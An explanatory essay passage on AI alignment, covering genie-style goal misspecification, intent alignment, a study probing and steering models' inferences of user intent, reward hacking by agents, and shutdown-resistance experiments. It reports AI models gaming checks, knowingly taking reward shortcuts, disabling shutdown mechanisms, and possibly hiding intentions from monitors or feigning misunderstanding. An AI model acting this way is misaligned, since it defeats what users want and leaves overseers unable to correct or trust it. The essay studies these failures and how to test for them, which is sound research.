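The worry is much older than computers. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, cites the myth of Tithonus, who gains immortality but not youth and withers without dying.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a fictional modern genie, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and their mother is still inside. The device doesn't take English, so the owner shows it a photo of her and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

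If the owner rules out one disaster, countless others remain, because she also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that judges outcomes as the wisher does, and that such a genie hardly needs a wish. In the first view's terms, the wording is missing far more bits of information than the owner could ever add by writing more.

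In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used the term perverse instantiation for an outcome that satisfies a stated goal but defeats its purpose. In one example, which *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes, a system has the final goal "Make us happy" and implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent system might know that this is not what its programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. Their intentions would matter to it only instrumentally, for instance in predicting when they might try to switch it off.

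The systems in these two examples fail for different reasons. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so a system that understood the request might have saved the mother. Bostrom's system understands what was meant and implants the electrodes anyway. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that its point was the complexity of human values, which affects how much someone has to get into a system's goals, and not what an AI would fail to understand.

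### What language models changed

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents make the problem much smaller. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make plans and act on them, and stores its goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Earlier agents learned from a reward function, which often failed to capture what the designers wanted. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. Another agent, in a boat-racing game, got points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled a lagoon hitting the same ones and never finished the race.

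With a language agent, the researchers could have written "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." A model like GPT-4 knows that flipping a brick over isn't stacking it. It also knows that keys are only useful for opening chests, so it has no reason to keep collecting them once every chest is open.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate the risk numerically, starting from an earlier estimate of about 10 percent for the chance that people lose control of a human-level AI with catastrophic results. With language agents, they estimate about 0.05 percent under one set of assumptions and 1.9 percent under a more cautious set. But these assumptions are about how much language agents help, so the results can't be evidence that language agents do help.

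Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says someone can fail to follow your instructions in at least two ways: the instructions may not capture what you want, or the person may not want to obey them. In Barnett's view, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, expected both problems to be hard to solve for AI. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. GPT-4 generally does what people intend, and Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically on a task like the cauldron.

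Barnett seems right about ordinary requests. The newest models in Zhang and Coston's tests almost always predicted the intended risk when given a short description of the setting, so they are unlikely to flood a room by misreading the word "fill". But most of the dispute is about whether GPT-4 cares about human values, and Barnett doesn't argue that it does.

### Knowing and caring

The usual reply is that "the genie knows but doesn't care". Barnett quotes Bensinger's explanation that programmers have to write a system's goal before the system is smart enough to help them with it. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the smarter system that develops later will understand the mistake, but correcting it wouldn't serve the system's existing goal. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this to people using contraceptives even though they know that natural selection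 "intended" sex for reproduction.

In a reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky distinguished getting something into a system's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said that MIRI's arguments were always about preferences. Soares likewise thinks that most of the alignment problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that choosing what to point it at is a smaller part. A trained network may have no single place that holds a goal, only a mix of habits that usually produce good behavior. If so, it is hard to know what the network would pursue in a situation unlike its training.

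In the comments on Barnett's essay, one reader summed up the optimistic position as a system whose code simply calls GPT and asks what is good. Another replied that a system could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. In either case, good advice helps only if the system acts on it. A third asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having them. This is a fair question, since people who make that claim rarely say what observation would prove them wrong. A fourth thought that current models do care, but that this might not survive much stronger optimization.

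The fourth position seems the most reasonable. Bensinger's argument assumes that the goal comes first and understanding later, but developers of language models work in the opposite order. A model first learns from text what people tend to mean, and developers then train it to follow instructions. They can reward it for doing what people mean, an idea it already has. This is an advantage over the genie. But the rewards depend on what human raters or computer programs can check, so a model may learn to pass the checks instead of doing what people mean.

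Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that a future model might have its own goals and work them into its plan for a Valentine's Day party. They think this is unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That reason is out of date, since developers now train models to be agents and the prompt typically lists the tools the model controls. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's better answer is that the plans are readable sentences, so a second model can check them before the agent acts. This check has limits, because advanced agents may hide their intentions in very long chains of reasoning, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

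### Trying and succeeding

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Christiano called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. It concerns the system's motives rather than its understanding, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction.

Suppose an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to get you what you want and is only wrong about what that is. An aligned system would also decide whether to ask which fruit you want by weighing the value of the answer against the annoyance of the question, as on the third view.

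For someone who types "clean up my downloads" and wants the duplicates removed, there are four cases:

| | The system is trying to do what the requester wants | The system is trying to get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the requester wants duplicates removed | It removes the duplicates | It empties the folder, because an empty folder scores best |
| It thinks the requester wants the files sorted | It sorts them, but would remove the duplicates if told | It empties the folder for the same reason |

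Better interpretation solves the problem in the middle column but makes no difference in the last. The earlier material on context, questions and formal language is therefore useful only as far as the system is trying to help.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and warns against inferring a system's motives from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having children, yet many people try not to have them. "What the person wants" is even harder to define, as the fifth view suggests. Christiano also considers errors about what people want less urgent than errors of motive. This is plausible for very capable systems, which should make fewer such errors, but a well-meaning agent can still misread a request and delete the only copy of a thesis.

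### Looking for intent inside six models

A system might also register what someone wants and then respond as if it hadn't. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this in six small open models. The test messages came from imaginary people sharing something they had made. Some wanted recognition and began by saying how proud they were, while others wanted an evaluation and asked for blunt criticism. Both kinds ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

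Kwon recorded each model's internal activations just before it began its reply and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to label them "recognition" or "evaluation". To check that the probe hadn't just memorized certain phrases, Kwon trained it on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on an eighth.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, the probe was right 74 percent of the time at layer 6 and 100 percent at layer 24 of 36. A classifier that saw only which words the message contained got 48 percent, no better than guessing. The probe reached 100 percent in all six models. It also reached 99 percent on versions of two models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they must have learned the distinction from text alone.

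In a harder version, the sender stated no preference and only mentioned what the birdhouse was for, either a birthday present for their mother or a portfolio piece. The probe still identified the implied wish 87 to 95 percent of the time, although the words alone were now enough to identify it 65 percent of the time.

The replies were much less consistent. This table shows how often the models respected a wish for recognition by not offering feedback. The last column is explained below.

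| Model | Normal replies | Replies with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Three of the models often offered feedback that the sender didn't want, even though the probe could detect the sender's wish in their activations. Kwon then tried steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations while it writes. The pattern came from a probe at whichever layer worked best for that model. Steering clearly improved the three weaker models, while the others had little room to improve.

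Kwon checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. On the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random patterns separated the two kinds of reply as well as the real one. The real pattern also had little in common with one that only distinguished replies with feedback from replies without it. Kwon takes these results as evidence that steering works through the model's representation of the sender's wish.

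But steering toward recognition also made the models less likely to criticize senders who had asked for criticism. The share who received any fell from 77 to 7 percent in one of these Qwen models, from 80 to 12 percent in the other, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama. The pattern can therefore influence replies, but a model that acted on what each sender wanted would have kept criticizing the people who asked for it.

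Plain instructions worked nearly as well. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65 to 93 percent. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45 percent, apparently because the model interpreted this as encouragement to help.

Kwon also reports that the probe could distinguish people who wanted support from people who wanted help with a problem 71 to 86 percent of the time, but steering on that distinction worked no better than steering with random patterns. Kwon's preregistered test of why some models act on the sender's wish and others don't was inconclusive.

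### From birdhouses to larger tasks

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model has drawn a conclusion from it. The probe learned from correct labels, which the model never saw. The activations could encode that someone sounded proud without the model inferring that this person would rather not hear about the birdhouse's flaws. The birthday and portfolio messages make this explanation less likely, but their vocabulary also contained more clues.

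Even if the models did know what was meant, their mistakes don't look like unwillingness to do it. A small model that offers tips on a birdhouse probably does so because its training rewarded helpful suggestions, and one explicit sentence mostly fixes it. Such a sentence would not make Bostrom's system remove the electrodes. Kwon's results are therefore evidence for a gap between knowing and doing, but not the kind that worries MIRI.

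The study's tasks also involved only two possible wishes and short replies, whereas an agent that reorganizes a company's files faces a great many possible goals, and whatever it registers at the start has to guide its actions hours later. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, apart from a partial test of one with 32 billion. Kwon expects the general pattern to hold in larger models but can't test this on the most capable ones, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the activations.

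A similar probe could be useful for studying agents such as those in *AM-Bench*, which often broke restrictions that the request described only vaguely. If a probe trained on other tasks could read the exact restriction from an agent's activations just before the agent broke it, better wording might not be enough to prevent this. If the probe found nothing, the agent probably hadn't worked out the restriction.

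### When training rewards the reading that is easiest to check

Reward hacking is the most direct way a system can learn to ignore what people mean. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as finding an effective but unintended way to get reward, often by optimizing the objective exactly as specified. It can happen when the score is flawed, as with the Lego brick, or when the training environment has a loophole.

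A system can also know what was meant and not do it when a request has several reasonable readings. Suppose a developer trains an agent on "clean up my downloads" and accepts either sorting the files or removing the duplicates, since both fit the words. A program can check for duplicates exactly, so an agent that removes them all scores 1. Sorting is partly a matter of taste, and a model that judges it gives good work 0.7 on average. The agent will score higher by always removing duplicates, even when a requester's other folders make it obvious they want sorting. The score doesn't depend on what the agent believes the requester wants, so a better understanding of people wouldn't change what it learns.

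Extra checks help only with problems someone has thought of. If the developer scores file sorting by whether any loose files remain, the agent can delete everything. If the developer also checks that every file still exists, the agent can put them all in one subfolder called "Stuff". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that checking only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, and recommends supervising those too. Supervising the steps would catch the deletion, but someone would still have to judge whether "Stuff" is a useful folder.

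*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the idea to everyday use. It describes a prompt as a lossy version of the user's intent, and says that an agent hacks the user's wording when it satisfies the prompt to the letter but violates the intent. This resembles the first view, but the paper goes too far in calling the failure "identical in structure" to the one in training. Nobody trains a finished agent on each request it receives. It will exploit a loophole only if it misreads the request or its earlier training taught it to look for loopholes.

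Agents often seem to know they are taking a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that they didn't need. They left the shortcut alone in 42.9 percent of runs, and the same agent could behave differently on tasks with the same structure. Another model read the runs that two judges both classified as reward hacking. It found that six of the agents showed awareness of what they were doing in 88 to 100 percent of these runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47 percent of its 34 such runs.

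A model can know that it is taking a shortcut without knowing that the requester would object. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its reward-hacking runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1 percent. It may have thought that a high score was all anyone wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 percent of its runs and submitted the result anyway. Simple misunderstanding does not explain those runs well, though the model may still have been unsure what the requester would accept.

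### Telling misunderstanding from unwillingness

Experiments on shutdown show how hard it is to tell whether a model misunderstood an instruction or knowingly disobeyed it. Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

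*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the clarity and strength of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. Ambiguity about priorities may explain part of this behavior, but it doesn't explain why models were less obedient when the same instruction was in the more authoritative place.

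In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader explains the Gemini result differently, suggesting that the model may see that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but not consider this a good enough reason to disobey an explicit order. Another replies that the case still provides little evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. The experiment can't settle this because "shutdown takes priority" is both a clearer and a more forceful instruction, so a confused system and a reluctant one might both obey it.

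A better experiment would change what the system knows without changing how forcefully anyone tells it to obey, and then do the reverse. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the system misunderstood | If it understood but had another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a separate copy, with the same context, what the requester wants | It gives the wrong answer | It gives the right answer |
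| Add a fact that settles the meaning, such as "these are the only copies" | Its behavior improves | Its behavior hardly changes |
| Keep the request the same but remove the reward for the unwanted action | Its behavior hardly changes | Its behavior improves |
| Use many tasks in which a misreading may lead to either more or less reward | Its errors go both ways | Its errors mostly bring more reward |

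If misreadings were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, ten independent misreadings would all raise it by chance only about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). Such a run wouldn't prove that the system was unwilling to do what was meant. The agent in the downloads example might have come to believe that "clean up" means removing duplicates, because that reading always scored best. The separate copy would then give the wrong answer too, and one added fact about what the requester wants should correct the mistake.

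The other tests also have weaknesses. A copy that has time to reflect on a question may notice things that a busy agent missed, so a right answer doesn't show that the agent knew. Changing the rewards can also reveal to the agent what the requester wants. And a system that was deliberately hiding its aims could pretend to misunderstand, answer the question wrongly and improve whenever someone seemed to be testing it. To detect this, researchers would need evidence from the system's activations, and would first have to show that their probes work on a model that is trying to mislead them.
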